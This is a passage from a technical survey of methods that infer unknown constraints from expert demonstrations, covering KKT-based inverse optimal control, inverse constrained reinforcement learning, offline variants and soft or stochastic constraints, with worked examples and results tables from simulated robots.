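3. λ · g(x) = 0. The multiplier is zero unless the solution lies exactly on the constraint's boundary.
4. J′(x) + λ · g′(x) = 0. If the price still has a slope at the solution, the constraint balances it.

A cart on a rail has the objective J(x) = (x − 10)², which is lowest at 10 metres, but the cart stops at 7 metres. The slope there is J′(7) = −6, so rolling further would still lower the objective. Condition 4 then requires λ · g′(7) = 6, so λ is not zero, and condition 3 gives g(7) = 0, which puts the boundary at 7 metres. If the constraint has the form g(x) = x − θ, then θ = 7 and λ = 6. If the cart had stopped at 10 metres, the slope and λ would both be zero, and we could conclude only that θ is at least 10.

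In the same example, if the operator stops 20 centimetres early out of caution, the calculation wrongly puts the boundary at 6.8 metres. If the true objective is minimised at 7 metres, there may be no constraint there. The function g(x) = 2(x − 7) with λ = 3 fits just as well, so a demonstration shows where the boundary is and which side is forbidden, but not how steeply g rises.

A whole trajectory needs a multiplier λₜ for the constraint at each step and another, νₜ, for the dynamics sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ). The Lagrangian combines them:

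L = Σ −r(sₜ, aₜ) + Σ νₜ · (sₜ₊₁ − f(sₜ, aₜ)) + Σ λₜ · g(sₜ, aₜ).

At a local optimum, the derivatives of L with respect to all the states and actions are zero. A planner knows g and looks for the trajectory. Constraint inference has the trajectory and looks for g, λ and ν. (The same conditions also help in learning temporal-logic formulas.)

Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, turn this search into a mixed-integer program, which has both whole-number and continuous variables. In one test, a seven-joint robot bartender had to serve drinks without spilling, hitting the furniture or making sweeping movements near the customer. Using five imperfect human demonstrations in virtual reality, the program computed 15 unknown constraint parameters in 17 seconds and fully recovered the safe and unsafe sets. The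 2019 sampling method did not identify the bar top and cabinet as forbidden. For a quadrotor flying between buildings, six computer-generated demonstrations were enough to estimate 23 parameters.

The subset guarantee still holds if the demonstrations are locally optimal and the form of the constraint is known, but not if the demonstrations are only roughly optimal. Local optimality is also weaker evidence than global optimality, because an infinitely thin barrier where a path bends is enough to make the path locally optimal. A single bend therefore does not prove that there is a solid obstacle behind it.

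The objective that the demonstrator minimizes can be partly unknown, as long as its possible values rule out implausible goals. Chou and colleagues learned nothing about the constraint from an objective with two weights that could be negative, because a demonstrator who wanted the longest possible path would take the detours even with no obstacle. With 20 weights, all positive, they recovered the whole constraint.

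*Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Wang and Berenson, 2021) does not assume a shape for the constraint. It uses the KKT conditions to find the points where demonstrations touch the constraint, then fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and its uncertainty everywhere. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) uses this uncertainty to choose the start and goal of the next demonstration. With a simulated quadcopter and an hourglass-shaped obstacle, its model classified 99.2% of 27,000 test points correctly, against 94.2% with randomly chosen starts and goals. An optimiser supplied these demonstrations, and people would probably touch the boundary less exactly.

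### Counterfactual KKT

All these KKT methods need the equations of motion. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) instead learns the dynamics from the demonstrations. Its method, Counterfactual KKT, trains one neural network, f̂, to predict the next state and another, g, to score state-action pairs, where a positive score means the pair is forbidden. The nominal reward must still be known and differentiable.

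The training loss for g has two parts. The KKT part is an average over the demonstrated steps:

L_KKT = average of [ ‖∇Lₜ‖² + 10 · max(g, 0)² + 0.01 · (λg)² + 0.1 · |g| ],

where Lₜ is the Lagrangian for one step. The first term is condition 4, the second penalises a positive score for anything the expert did, and the third is condition 3. The last keeps g close to zero on the demonstrations, since otherwise the network could give every step a large negative score.

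This is a loose version of the KKT conditions. The multiplier λ is a fixed function of g rather than a variable to solve for, and the loss treats each step separately, although the true conditions link neighbouring steps through ν. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version that links the steps, but its losses became infinite or undefined on two tasks, and the robots earned very little reward on the others.

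The second part replaces unsafe data with imagined trajectories. Starting from a demonstrated state, the method adds random noise to the expert's next 24 actions, 64 times over. It runs each variant through f̂, along with the expert's own actions, and adds an estimate of the reward still to come after the last step. This estimate stops a variant from winning by grabbing reward early and ending up in a bad state. The method keeps the variants that beat the expert and penalises low scores on them:

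L_CF = average over kept variants of max(m − ḡ, 0)²,

where ḡ is the mean of g along the variant and m is a positive margin.

The justification is the 2018 argument about lower-cost trajectories. Zhang and colleagues prove that every kept variant breaks the constraint at some step if the expert is globally optimal and the dynamics and reward estimates are exact. Neither assumption holds exactly in practice, and L_CF raises the score of the whole variant, not just the step that breaks the constraint. They therefore checked the variants against the true constraints of five simulated robot tasks. Depending on the task, 92% to 100% of the kept variants violated the constraint at some step, and 75% to 100% of their individual steps were violations.

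Both parts of the loss are necessary. The network rejected every step in a set of recorded runs when trained on L_CF alone, and it was too permissive on four of the five tasks when trained on L_KKT alone. For an ant-like robot with a speed limit, the network trained on L_KKT alone accepted 99% of the recorded steps and the full method accepted 68%, while 77% were actually allowed. The full method accepted too few steps on all five tasks, so, like maximum-likelihood methods, it tends to learn constraints that are too strict.

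### Results against an offline baseline

Zhang and colleagues compared their method, Counterfactual KKT, mainly with ICSDICE, which learns a constraint from expert demonstrations plus recorded runs that may break it. In four simulated mazes, they measured the overlap between the learned and true forbidden regions, where 1 is a perfect match. Counterfactual KKT averaged 0.707 and ICSDICE 0.425.

On the five robot tasks, they trained a policy under each learned constraint and counted how many steps in a 1,000-step run violated the true constraint, averaged over ten random seeds.

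| Simulated robot | What is forbidden | ICSDICE | Counterfactual KKT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Forward speed above 0.5 | 87.5 | 2.8 |
| Ant | Combined joint speed above 1 | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| Hopper | Foot joint bent beyond 0.3 | 110.6 | 17.6 |
| Half-cheetah | Position below −3 | 83.0 | 54.3 |
| Walker | Forward speed above 1 | 170.1 | 74.3 |

Counterfactual KKT earned more reward than ICSDICE on the ant with limited joint speed and on the hopper, but less on the other three tasks. The half-cheetah result is weak evidence, because the standard deviation across seeds was about 50 for both methods.

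The comparison relies more on unsafe data than the paper's title suggests. The constraint network was trained on only the 50,000 expert steps, while ICSDICE also used 200,000 recorded steps from worse policies. But the policies in the table were also trained on those 200,000 steps, after the learned constraint had filtered them, so the steps still had to be collected.

The method also depends on an accurate reward. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the true reward with a neural network trained to predict its values, violations rose to 133.5 on the half-cheetah and 89.4 on the ant with limited joint speed, both higher than with ICSDICE. The KKT conditions use the reward's slopes, which a network can get wrong even when it predicts the values well. Training the network to match both the true values and the true slopes reduced violations on all five tasks, but this requires the true reward's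 formula.

If the form of the constraint is known, the learned dynamics can be used directly in a mixed-integer program, with no network for g. From a single demonstration, the program estimated the half-cheetah's position limit as −2.98 (the true value was −3). A version of ICSDICE with the same form of constraint gave −1.23. For an ant with the same limit, the program gave −2.05 and ICSDICE gave −3.99, so both were off by about one unit.

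### Assumptions and data compared with ICRL

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) alternates between training a policy under the current constraint and updating the constraint. ICSDICE is an offline variant that learns from recorded data without new trials. Inverse optimal control makes stronger assumptions and needs less data.

| | Control methods with known dynamics | Counterfactual KKT | ICRL |
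|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Equations, or a simulator for sampling | Learned from demonstrations | No equations, but usually a simulator or real system for trials |
| Nominal reward | Known, sometimes up to a few weights | Known and differentiable | Usually known |
| Constraint | Grid, simple shapes or Gaussian process | Neural network | Usually a neural network |
| Data besides demonstrations | None | None for the constraint | New trials, or recorded runs that may be unsafe |
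| Guarantee | Subset of the true constraint, under conditions | Only with exact models and an optimal expert | Few |

As Liu and colleagues point out, ICRL can train a controller without modelling the dynamics, which helps when contact, friction or other people make the equations hard to write. It can also handle random dynamics, whereas the KKT methods above assume that each action has one definite result. However, ICRL has to explore, and its policy may break the constraint while ICRL is still learning it, which is acceptable in a simulator but not with a real car.

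## Neural-network constraints in continuous control

Scobee and Sastry's search visits every state and picks from a list of candidate constraints, which is infeasible for a simulated ant-like robot whose state consists of 113 numbers. Malik, Anwar and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, kept the same likelihood but replaced the list with a neural network. Their paper gave ICRL its name.

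### A network in place of a list

The network is a feasibility function ζ(s, a), a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that action a is allowed in state s. The feasibility of a trajectory is the product over its steps, ζ(τ) = ζ(s₁, a₁) · ζ(s₂, a₂) · …, so a single step near 0 condemns the whole trajectory. Malik and colleagues put this product where Scobee and Sastry had a yes-or-no test:

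P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) · ζ(τ) / Z,

where Z sums the numerator over all possible trajectories. To make the demonstrations more likely, the program moves the network's weights along the gradient

(average of ∇ log ζ(τ) over the expert's trajectories) − (average of ∇ log ζ(τ) over the policy's trajectories).

The policy is the maximum-entropy agent for the current ζ, so it behaves as the expert would if the current constraint were correct. The first average raises feasibility wherever the expert went, and the second lowers it wherever the policy went. The two effects cancel where the expert and the policy went equally often.

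If the robot is again on A3 with the key, and ζ is 1 everywhere except for entering the wet cell, where it is f, the policy crosses the wet cell with probability e⁻²f / (e⁻²f + e⁻⁴). This is 0.88 for f = 1, 0.42 for f = 0.1 and 0.07 for f = 0.01. The gradient with respect to log f is the expert's crossing rate minus the policy's. If the expert never crosses, training therefore keeps lowering f towards 0, but ever more slowly. If the expert crosses on one run in ten, training lowers f to about 0.015, where the policy also crosses on one run in ten. The network then still rates the wet cell as almost certainly forbidden, whereas Scobee and Sastry's search would have removed it from the list of candidate constraints after the first crossing.

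### The training loop

Malik and colleagues alternate between the policy and the network:

1. Train a policy to maximise the nominal reward plus a bonus for variety, while keeping the average of 1 − ζ(τ) below a small limit α. A multiplier λ sets the price of each unit of cost and rises for as long as the policy exceeds the limit.
2. Run the policy and record its trajectories.
3. Update the network with the gradient above, minus the gradient of a penalty δ · Σ |1 − ζ(τ)| over the expert's and the policy's trajectories.
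4. Repeat step 3 several times on the same recordings, then return to step 1.

The limit α has to be slightly above zero because the network's output never quite reaches 1, so every trajectory has some cost. The penalty in step 3 pulls all feasibility values towards 1, so the network lowers a feasibility value only if this makes the demonstrations noticeably more likely. Scobee and Sastry's threshold similarly excludes constraints that raise the likelihood of the demonstrations too little.

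Step 1 is by far the slowest, since it means solving a whole reinforcement learning problem. Step 4 saves simulation by reusing trajectories from an older policy, and importance sampling corrects for their age. Each recorded step gets the weight

ω(s, a) = ζ_new(s, a) / ζ_old(s, a).

If the updates have lowered the feasibility of entering the wet cell from 0.5 to 0.1, each recorded entry counts a fifth as much. The weights become unreliable when the policy implied by the new network differs a lot from the old one. Malik and colleagues therefore estimate the KL divergence between the two policies from the weights, in both directions, and return to step 1 once it exceeds a bound. Both the weights and the early stopping were important in their tests on a half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner.

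One of their tasks was a small track on which an agent should drive clockwise laps and earns 3 points whenever it drives onto a dollar tile. An agent trained only on this reward moves back and forth on one tile and outscores the expert. In the other two tasks, the half-cheetah and ant robots earn reward for distance and can run backwards more easily, but a hidden rule forbids positions below −3. ICRL and a variant of GAIL both matched the expert's performance. GAIL is a standard imitation method that trains a network to tell the expert's steps from the agent's and rewards the agent for steps the network mistakes for the expert's. However, the GAIL variant's constraints were far too strict when Malik and colleagues transferred them to other robots.

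They acknowledge that their formula holds only for deterministic dynamics, that they handle only hard constraints, and that some systems, such as industrial plants, are hard to simulate.

### A benchmark with hidden limits

Like most early papers on the subject, *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* used its own choice of tasks. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* provides a common set, consisting of five robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, each with a hidden limit on its position, and a highway built from drone recordings of German traffic. In each of the 3,041 highway scenarios, the agent steers one car among the recorded ones. The demonstrations come from agents that knew the limits during training, and the limits are placed so that an agent earns more reward by ignoring them.

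The benchmark measures the violation rate, which is the share of test runs that break the limit at least once, and the feasible reward, which is the reward the agent collects before its first violation. The table gives both, over 100 test runs, for the GAIL variant, Malik and colleagues' method, and VICRL. VICRL was introduced with the benchmark and learns a probability distribution over constraints instead of a single constraint.

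| Task | Hidden limit | GAIL variant | Malik and colleagues | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | position ≥ −3 | 3,480 / 0% | 3,020 / 40% | 3,810 / 0% |
| Ant | position ≥ −3 | 7,210 / 0% | 8,550 / 0% | 13,700 / 2% |
| Pendulum | position ≥ −0.015 | 0.85 / 100% | 1.02 / 73% | 6.64 / 39% |
| Walker | position ≥ −3 | 28.4 / 0% | 127 / 19% | 93.4 / 7% |
| Swimmer | position ≤ 0.5 | 578 / 42% | 63.7 / 88% | 191 / 59% |
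| Highway, speed | ≤ 40 m/s | −19.3 / 14% | 0.97 / 31% | −0.90 / 24% |
| Highway, distance | ≥ 20 m | −17.0 / 19% | 2.15 / 41% | 4.60 / 31% |

A low violation rate means little on its own, because in the highway rows the GAIL variant broke the limits least but drove worst. Both measures also evaluate the policy, not the constraint, so a constraint that forbids half the road can score well if the other half is enough for the task.

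Scores from different papers in this field are rarely comparable. The 40% for the half-cheetah does not necessarily contradict the 2021 result on the same limit. Malik and colleagues counted violations per time step, so a single violation in a long run barely changes the rate, and the benchmark changed some of the reward terms.

Further tests on the half-cheetah used sets of demonstrations in which 20%, 50% or 80% broke the limit. Malik and colleagues' method was the most robust of the four tested (the fourth was a plain classifier), as the wet-cell calculation would suggest, but it too got much worse at 80%. Moderate random noise in the dynamics did no harm and sometimes helped, because it made the learned constraints stricter. When the highway task imposed both limits at once, violations stayed about the same and the reward fell sharply.

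### Three nested problems

These were the results of 2022, and they left a lot of room for improvement. One explanation is that the training problem is too complicated. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a formulation of ICRL as a game with three levels:

max over costs c, max over multipliers λ > 0, min over policies π of
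J(π_E, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc),

where π_E is the expert's policy and J(π, r) is the expected total reward of π under r. The expression is the expert's lead over the policy when each unit of cost c carries the price λ. The policy tries to make this lead as small as possible, which means earning as much as it can. The cost and the multiplier try to make it as large as possible, which means finding prices under which nobody beats the expert.

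For the robot on A3 with the key, the expert's detour scores −4 and the short route scores −2, so the expert's lead is −2 without a cost. Adding a cost of 1 on the wet cell, with λ = 2, lowers the short route's score to −4 and raises the lead to 0. The lead cannot exceed 0 because a policy can always copy the expert.

None of the three levels is fully optimized during training. The policy needs millions of simulated steps to adapt to a new cost, so the network learns from a half-trained policy while the policy trains against a changing cost. The multiplier λ also has to adjust. If an update to the network doubles the cost of a region, λ is twice as high as it should be, and the policy is overly conservative until λ comes down. Hugessen and colleagues had this problem when they rebuilt ICRL on soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. They tried six combinations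 of learning rates for the cost and the multiplier, and none worked consistently across the five robots.

### Doing without the multiplier

In the wet-cell example, a cost of 1 with λ = 2 has the same effect as a cost of 2 with λ = 1 or a cost of 0.5 with λ = 4, because only the product of the cost and λ matters. If the network can output 2, the multiplier is redundant.

Hugessen and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Suppose the class of cost functions is closed under positive scaling, meaning that if it contains c it also contains λc for every λ ≥ 0. Then the three-level game has the same value as the two-level game

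max over c, min over π of J(π_E, r − c) − J(π, r − c).

The two games have the same value. Setting λ = 1 turns the first game into the second, so the first game's value is at least as large as the second's. Every λc in the first game also belongs to the class, so the second game's value is at least as large as the first's.

The two-level game is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, except that part of the reward is known and the program learns only a correction to it. By the second half of the theorem, every solution of the ordinary problem also solves the ICRL problem if rewards and costs are weighted sums of the same fixed features and the set of policies is compact (which ensures that a best policy exists).

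The multiplier matters in constrained reinforcement learning because the cost function is given and the algorithm must find the right weight for it. In the inverse problem, the algorithm learns the cost function itself, so it can learn the weight as part of that function.

The theorem describes the best solutions but not how easily training finds them. Its second half also allows weights of either sign, so a "cost" could reward the agent, which a constraint never does. Hugessen and colleagues prevent this in practice by keeping costs positive.

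A standard ICRL network does not fit the theorem, because its output passes through a sigmoid, a function that squeezes every number into the range from 0 to 1. Doubling a cost of 0.8 would leave that range. Hugessen and colleagues therefore changed the output, along with two other parts of the training:

- **Bounded costs.** The simple version clips the cost to between 0 and 20 and rescales the rewards. The better version leaves the cost free to grow but adds a penalty on c(s, a)² over the expert's steps, where the cost should be zero.
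- **Separate critics.** A critic is a network that predicts the total future reward of an action. One critic learns the nominal reward, which never changes, and another learns the cost, which does. The policy follows the first minus the second.
- **Resets.** Networks that train for a long time on a changing target lose some of their ability to adapt. Periodically resetting the last layer counters this. When combined with separate critics, the reset applies only to the cost critic.

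They compared their method with the benchmark's version of Malik and colleagues' algorithm on the five robots, using five random seeds and 5 million simulated steps per run. They summarised each measure in four ways, including the mean and the median, with 95% confidence intervals. The simple version had a significantly lower violation rate on three of the four summaries. The version with all the changes was significantly better on all four summaries of feasible reward and on three for violations.

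Most of the gain came from the penalty on the expert's costs. Separate critics and resets did not help on their own but helped slightly when combined.

Results varied considerably across the five robots. On three, at least one version earned clearly more reward than the ICRL baseline without more violations, while on the other two the confidence intervals overlapped. The comparison also mixes two changes, since the new method trains its policies with SAC and the baseline uses the older algorithm PPO. Hugessen and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning always wins. They do show that using the multiplier needs to be justified by better results, and that much of the earlier difficulty came from the methods rather than the problem itself.

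*Lane-Following with Simple ICRL* describes a follow-up in which a small driving robot learned the rule "stay in the right-hand lane" on top of a reward for speed. On the larger of two simulated loops, the robot spent almost twice as much time in its lane as one trained on speed alone. Two robots that did not separate the rule from the reward, one with a hand-designed reward and one that learned its whole reward from the expert, mostly stayed in lane but hardly moved. The learned policy also managed a few turns on a physical track.

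The learned cost can still serve as a constraint in a new task, with a new multiplier. However, Yue et al. (2025) argue in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that using it as a plain reward correction may not keep the agent safe in a new environment.

### States nobody has labelled

Another criticism is that the gradient lowers feasibility wherever the policy goes, including places the expert also visits. If the policy passes through a cell on three runs in ten and the expert on one in ten, the net update lowers the cell's feasibility, even though the expert's visit proves that the cell is allowed. Peng and Billard (2024), in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, blame this conflict for slow training and for maps in which demonstrated states are marked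 as forbidden.

They borrow a technique from machine learning for data in which some examples have a positive label and the rest have none. The expert's states are positive, that is, allowed. The policy's states are unlabelled, because even a trajectory that cheats passes through plenty of allowed states on the way. Each round has three steps:

1. Run the policy from the same starting points as the demonstrations and keep only the trajectories that earn more than the expert did. As in Chou and colleagues' argument, these must break a rule somewhere.
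2. Measure how far each of their states lies from the nearest demonstrated states. Label those beyond a threshold distance as forbidden and ignore the others.
3. Train an ordinary classifier on the demonstrated states and the forbidden ones, including those from earlier rounds, so that the network does not forget them.

An earlier paper, *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (2024), trained a classifier to separate demonstrated from unlabelled states and then shifted its decision threshold. The distance step avoids assuming that the expert and the policy cover the allowed region in similar ways, which they seldom do.

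In one test, a robot arm had to infer a speed limit for each direction of movement from 30 demonstrations. Over eight runs, the learned forbidden region overlapped the true one with a score of 0.87, compared with 0.77 for Malik and colleagues' method. The arm broke the limit on 3.5% of steps, compared with 28.1% under their method. Their violation rate had a standard deviation of 19 points between runs, which fits the complaint about instability.

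However, the results depend heavily on the threshold distance. If it is zero, nearly every state the expert did not visit becomes forbidden. For an arm avoiding cylinders in three dimensions, the method found 94% of the forbidden region, but only 48% of what it marked as forbidden really was, so the learned constraint was also much too strict. On the half-cheetah, Peng and Billard chose the threshold by assuming that about 80% of the states an unconstrained policy visits are forbidden, a figure nobody would know in a new task.

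### Learning from recordings alone

All of these methods run a partly trained policy in a simulator. *Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation* (Quan, Xu and Liu, 2024) presents ICSDICE, an offline method for cases where no good simulator exists and trials are dangerous. Zhang and colleagues used ICSDICE as a baseline.

Methods of this family describe a policy by how often it visits each state-action pair, d(s, a), with later visits counting for less. They never run the policy. Instead they give each recorded step the weight

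w(s, a) = d(s, a) / d_data(s, a),

where d_data is the frequency in the recordings. A step that makes up 2% of the data but would make up 10% of the policy's steps gets a weight of 5. A side condition, the Bellman flow constraint, keeps the frequencies physically possible: the agent can be in a state only as often as it starts there or arrives from somewhere else. Finding the best weights is then an optimisation over a fixed dataset.

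ICSDICE searches for "superior" distributions, those that would collect more reward than the expert, and infers the constraint from them. It applies the earlier argument, that whatever beats the expert must be violating a constraint, to visit frequencies instead of trajectories. Quan and colleagues also encourage the learned constraint to be sparse, so that it forbids few things and is more likely to hold elsewhere.

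ICSDICE beat the baselines of the time, though Counterfactual KKT has since achieved fewer constraint violations. OSIL, another offline variant from 2026 by Burnwal, Bhatt and colleagues, uses no reward and learns a cost from examples of behaviour to avoid.

### Safe behaviour without an explicit constraint

Two methods from 2026 learn a safe policy directly, without recovering the constraint. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, object to multiplying feasibilities along a trajectory. If each step of a 200-step trajectory is 99% likely to be allowed, the product is only 0.13. Under the product, an agent that has made one doubtful move also gains nothing by returning to safety.

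Their method, SafeQIL, judges single steps. It trains a network p(s) to estimate how likely it is that a state comes from the demonstrations, and defines the reward of a step as

p(s) · r(s, a) + (1 − p(s)) · log p(s).

The agent receives the task's reward in familiar states. When it enters an unfamiliar state, it receives mostly a penalty until it returns to a familiar one. The agent learns Q-values, the expected total of these rewards after each action. SafeQIL also discourages Q-values in unfamiliar states from exceeding those of comparable demonstrated steps, so that the agent doesn't seek out unfamiliar states for their large rewards.

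Papadopoulos and Vouros tested it on four tasks from the Safety-Gymnasium suite, using 40 human keyboard demonstrations per task. The table gives average reward and safety cost (lower is better) per episode over three seeds. The ICRL column shows the safer of two settings they tried.

| Task | SafeQIL | ICRL | VICRL | No constraint (SAC) | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 5.3 / 34 | −0.5 / 43 | 21.9 / 63 | 27.5 / 49 | 11.4 / 0 |
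| Drive in a circle | 27.1 / 29 | 8.2 / 34 | 26.3 / 5 | 58.8 / 392 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Press a button | −3.8 / 70 | −15.8 / 146 | −14.1 / 35 | 19.5 / 299 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Push a box | −0.6 / 57 | 1.2 / 179 | −9.1 / 56 | 1.5 / 245 | 7.5 / 0 |

SafeQIL had a lower cost than ICRL on every task. VICRL was safer on three of the four, but it hardly did the task on the last two. People never incurred a cost, and on three tasks they earned far more reward than SafeQIL, which finished the last two with negative rewards. Methods that seem to nearly solve tasks with a limit like "position at least −3" still do much worse than a person with a keyboard when there are several obstacles to avoid.

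The evidence for the cap on Q-values is weak. On the goal task, removing the cap lowered the average cost from 34 to 29, though results varied much more across the three seeds without it.

Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026), in *DexDICE*, work offline and avoid a cost function on principle, since many different costs explain the same demonstrations. They ask for two sets of demonstrations, one from a careful expert who may be slow and one from a fast expert who may break rules. DexDICE then finds the policy whose visit frequencies d are as close as possible to the fast expert's, d_P, without leaving the states and actions that the careful expert's distribution d_S covers:

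minimise D_KL(d ‖ d_P) subject to d(s, a) = 0 wherever d_S(s, a) = 0.

Earlier offline methods pushed the policy to visit states about as often as the careful expert did, so it also copied the expert's slowness. The method of Seo and colleagues restricts where the policy may go but not how often it goes there. They prove that a policy that meets this restriction exactly stays out of unsafe regions with high probability. They report large gains over the baselines in simulation and on a real mobile robot that learned from human remote control.

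As they point out, the condition is itself a hard constraint that forbids everything the careful expert never does. Scobee and Sastry deliberately avoided this solution, and it works here only because the careful demonstrations have to cover a wide range of behaviour. There must also be a policy that stays within what both experts do. Suppose the careful operator always takes the dry detour and the fast one always crosses the wet cell. Then no route to the door lies within both sets of demonstrations, and the method cannot work unless the fast operator sometimes takes the detour too.

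## Soft constraints and uncertainty about what is forbidden

DexDICE, like most of the methods so far, forbids states and actions outright. A method that infers such hard rules can miss one when an expert breaks it or has bad luck. In the three-corridor example, the greedy search dropped the rule against the closed corridor because one demonstrator out of ten took it. On the slippery floor, a move out of B4 slides the robot into the wet cell one time in twenty, so even a careful operator will probably record a wet robot within a few dozen runs, and the search will treat the wet cell as allowed.

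### Telling bad luck from bad choices

The maximum-entropy model can be adapted to random dynamics. A trajectory is unpredictable both because the expert's choices vary and because the environment responds to them at random. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) splits the entropy of a trajectory, a measure of its unpredictability, into these two parts. The expert's part, called the causal entropy, is the sum over all time steps of how unpredictable the expert's action is given what the expert knows by then. Maximising the total entropy would favour experts who seek out slippery floors, since slipping makes trajectories more varied. Maximising only the causal entropy avoids this because it leaves out the environment's randomness.

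An expert who fits this model obeys three equations, which a program solves backwards from the last time step:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[ V(s′) ]

V(s) = ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)), summed over the allowed actions

π(a | s) = exp( Q(s, a) − V(s) )

These equations take the average E over next states, whereas the older approximation multiplies exp(R(τ)) by the transition probabilities. Suppose an action leads with equal chance to a state worth 0 or a state worth −10. These equations give this gamble a value of −5. The older approximation gives it ln(½ + ½·e⁻¹⁰) ≈ −0.69, as if the expert could choose the better outcome.

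McPherson, Stocking and Sastry build a constraint search on these equations in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*. They also replace the strict ban on a state x with a tolerated risk ψ(x). An action is allowed only if

P(next state is x | s, a) ≤ ψ(x) for every constrained state x.

The ban on x is strict when ψ(x) = 0 and absent when ψ(x) = 1. The method sets ψ(x) to the lowest value consistent with the demonstrations, which is the highest probability of entering x that the expert accepted in any recorded action. It also keeps ψ(x) high enough that every neighbouring state has at least one allowed action. On the slippery floor, the operator's moves out of B4 give ψ(A4) = 0.05. Stepping from A3 into the wet cell therefore stays forbidden even if a recording shows the robot sliding into it, because the estimate depends on the risk the operator accepted,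 not on the outcome.

A deliberate crossing still removes the rule, because it has a probability of 1 and raises ψ(A4) to 1. The limit also applies to each step separately. Ten moves with a 5% risk each are all legal, but together they have about a 40% chance of wetting the robot.

To rank the candidates, the search compares the value of the starting state with and without each one:

F = exp(V with the candidate) / exp(V without it).

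The candidate with the smallest F makes the demonstrations most likely. With deterministic dynamics, F equals 1 − m(C), so this search generalizes the earlier one. A single backward pass computes F for every candidate, and the computing time grows with problem size as it did before.

McPherson and colleagues tested the search on a simulated grid with 100 demonstrations, where each move had a 10% chance of going in one of the seven other directions. The first five constraints it selected were correct. The sixth was wrong and lay just outside the area the demonstrations covered. The test fixed the tolerance at 0.25 for every state, so it did not check whether the method can estimate an expert's tolerance. The setting was also easy, because a slip enters any particular neighbouring cell with a probability of only 1.4%, so a tolerance of 0.25 effectively just forbids steering into the cell.

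*Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2023) applies the same principle to a learned cost function. The policy maximises reward plus causal entropy, subject to the constraint that the expert's average feature counts exceed the policy's by at most a small α.

### Learning a cost that stays within a budget

A limit on the average total cost can allow for deliberate violations as well as accidental ones. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022) were the first to learn such limits from demonstrations, in *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*. Their example limits average energy use to 3 units per run.

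The nominal reward is known, and the user fixes the budget ε. Fixing it loses nothing in principle, because doubling both the cost function and the budget leaves the constraint unchanged. Starting from an empty set of policies Π, the method alternates between two steps:

1. Find the policy π that maximises J(π, r) subject to J(π, c) ≤ ε, and add it to Π.
2. Find the cost function c that maximises the lowest J(π, c) among the policies in Π, subject to J(π_E, c) ≤ ε.

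The second step chooses costs that make the cost of every policy found so far as high as possible while keeping the expert within the budget. Suppose the robot stands on A3 with the key, the expert crosses the wet cell on one run in ten, the budget is 0.1 and costs lie between 0 and 1. The first policy always crosses. Step 2 then gives the wet cell a cost of 1 and the detour a cost of 0, so the expert's average cost is exactly 0.1. The next policy may cross on at most one run in ten, so it behaves like the expert, because the estimated constraint allows the expert's occasional violations.

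Gaurav and colleagues prove that this loop ends with the expert's behaviour if rewards are non-negative, there are finitely many policies, and no other policy earns exactly the expert's reward. The proof uses the reward itself as the cost function, scaled so that the expert exactly uses up the budget. Until the loop reaches the expert, every policy it finds earns more than the expert and so exceeds this budget. This cost function only forbids earning more than the expert, so it contains no information about wet cells. The theorem guarantees imitation but not recovery of the true constraint, and Gaurav and colleagues acknowledge that their practical method may not recover it either.

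The practical version also gives up the guarantee of imitation. It replaces the lowest cost in Π with the average cost of a mixture of past policies, π_mix, and trains a neural network to minimise

−J(π_mix, c) + λ · max(0, J(π_E, c) − ε).

The mixture gives more weight to policies and trajectories that differ from the expert's. A second network learns which steps are typical of the expert, and a trajectory's weight is the share of its steps that are atypical. The weighting reduces a conflict that Peng and Billard later criticised, in which training raises and lowers the cost of the same states at once. Keeping the past policies mattered more than the weights. When Gaurav and colleagues trained against only the latest policy, training diverged or cycled on one of the grids.

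They measured the mean squared error between the learned and the true constraint over five random seeds (lower is better).

| Task | GAIL variant | Malik and colleagues | Gaurav and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid A | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Grid B | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Cart with pole, stay on the right | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Cart with pole, no outward pushes near the ends | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
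| Ant, position ≥ −1 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| Half-cheetah, position ≥ −1 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

The two cart tasks suit a soft constraint particularly well because the cart may start inside the costly region, so even a perfect expert incurs some cost. A hard constraint cannot describe this. A more accurate constraint did not always produce better behaviour. On the half-cheetah, the policy from Malik and colleagues' method matched the expert's distribution of positions more closely, although results varied a lot between seeds.

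Random dynamics did little harm. On a slippery version of grid A, the error was 0.02 when 10% of moves slipped, 0.03 at 30% and 0.08 at 50%. Gaurav and colleagues suggest that a little slipping helps because it leads the robot to visit more states.

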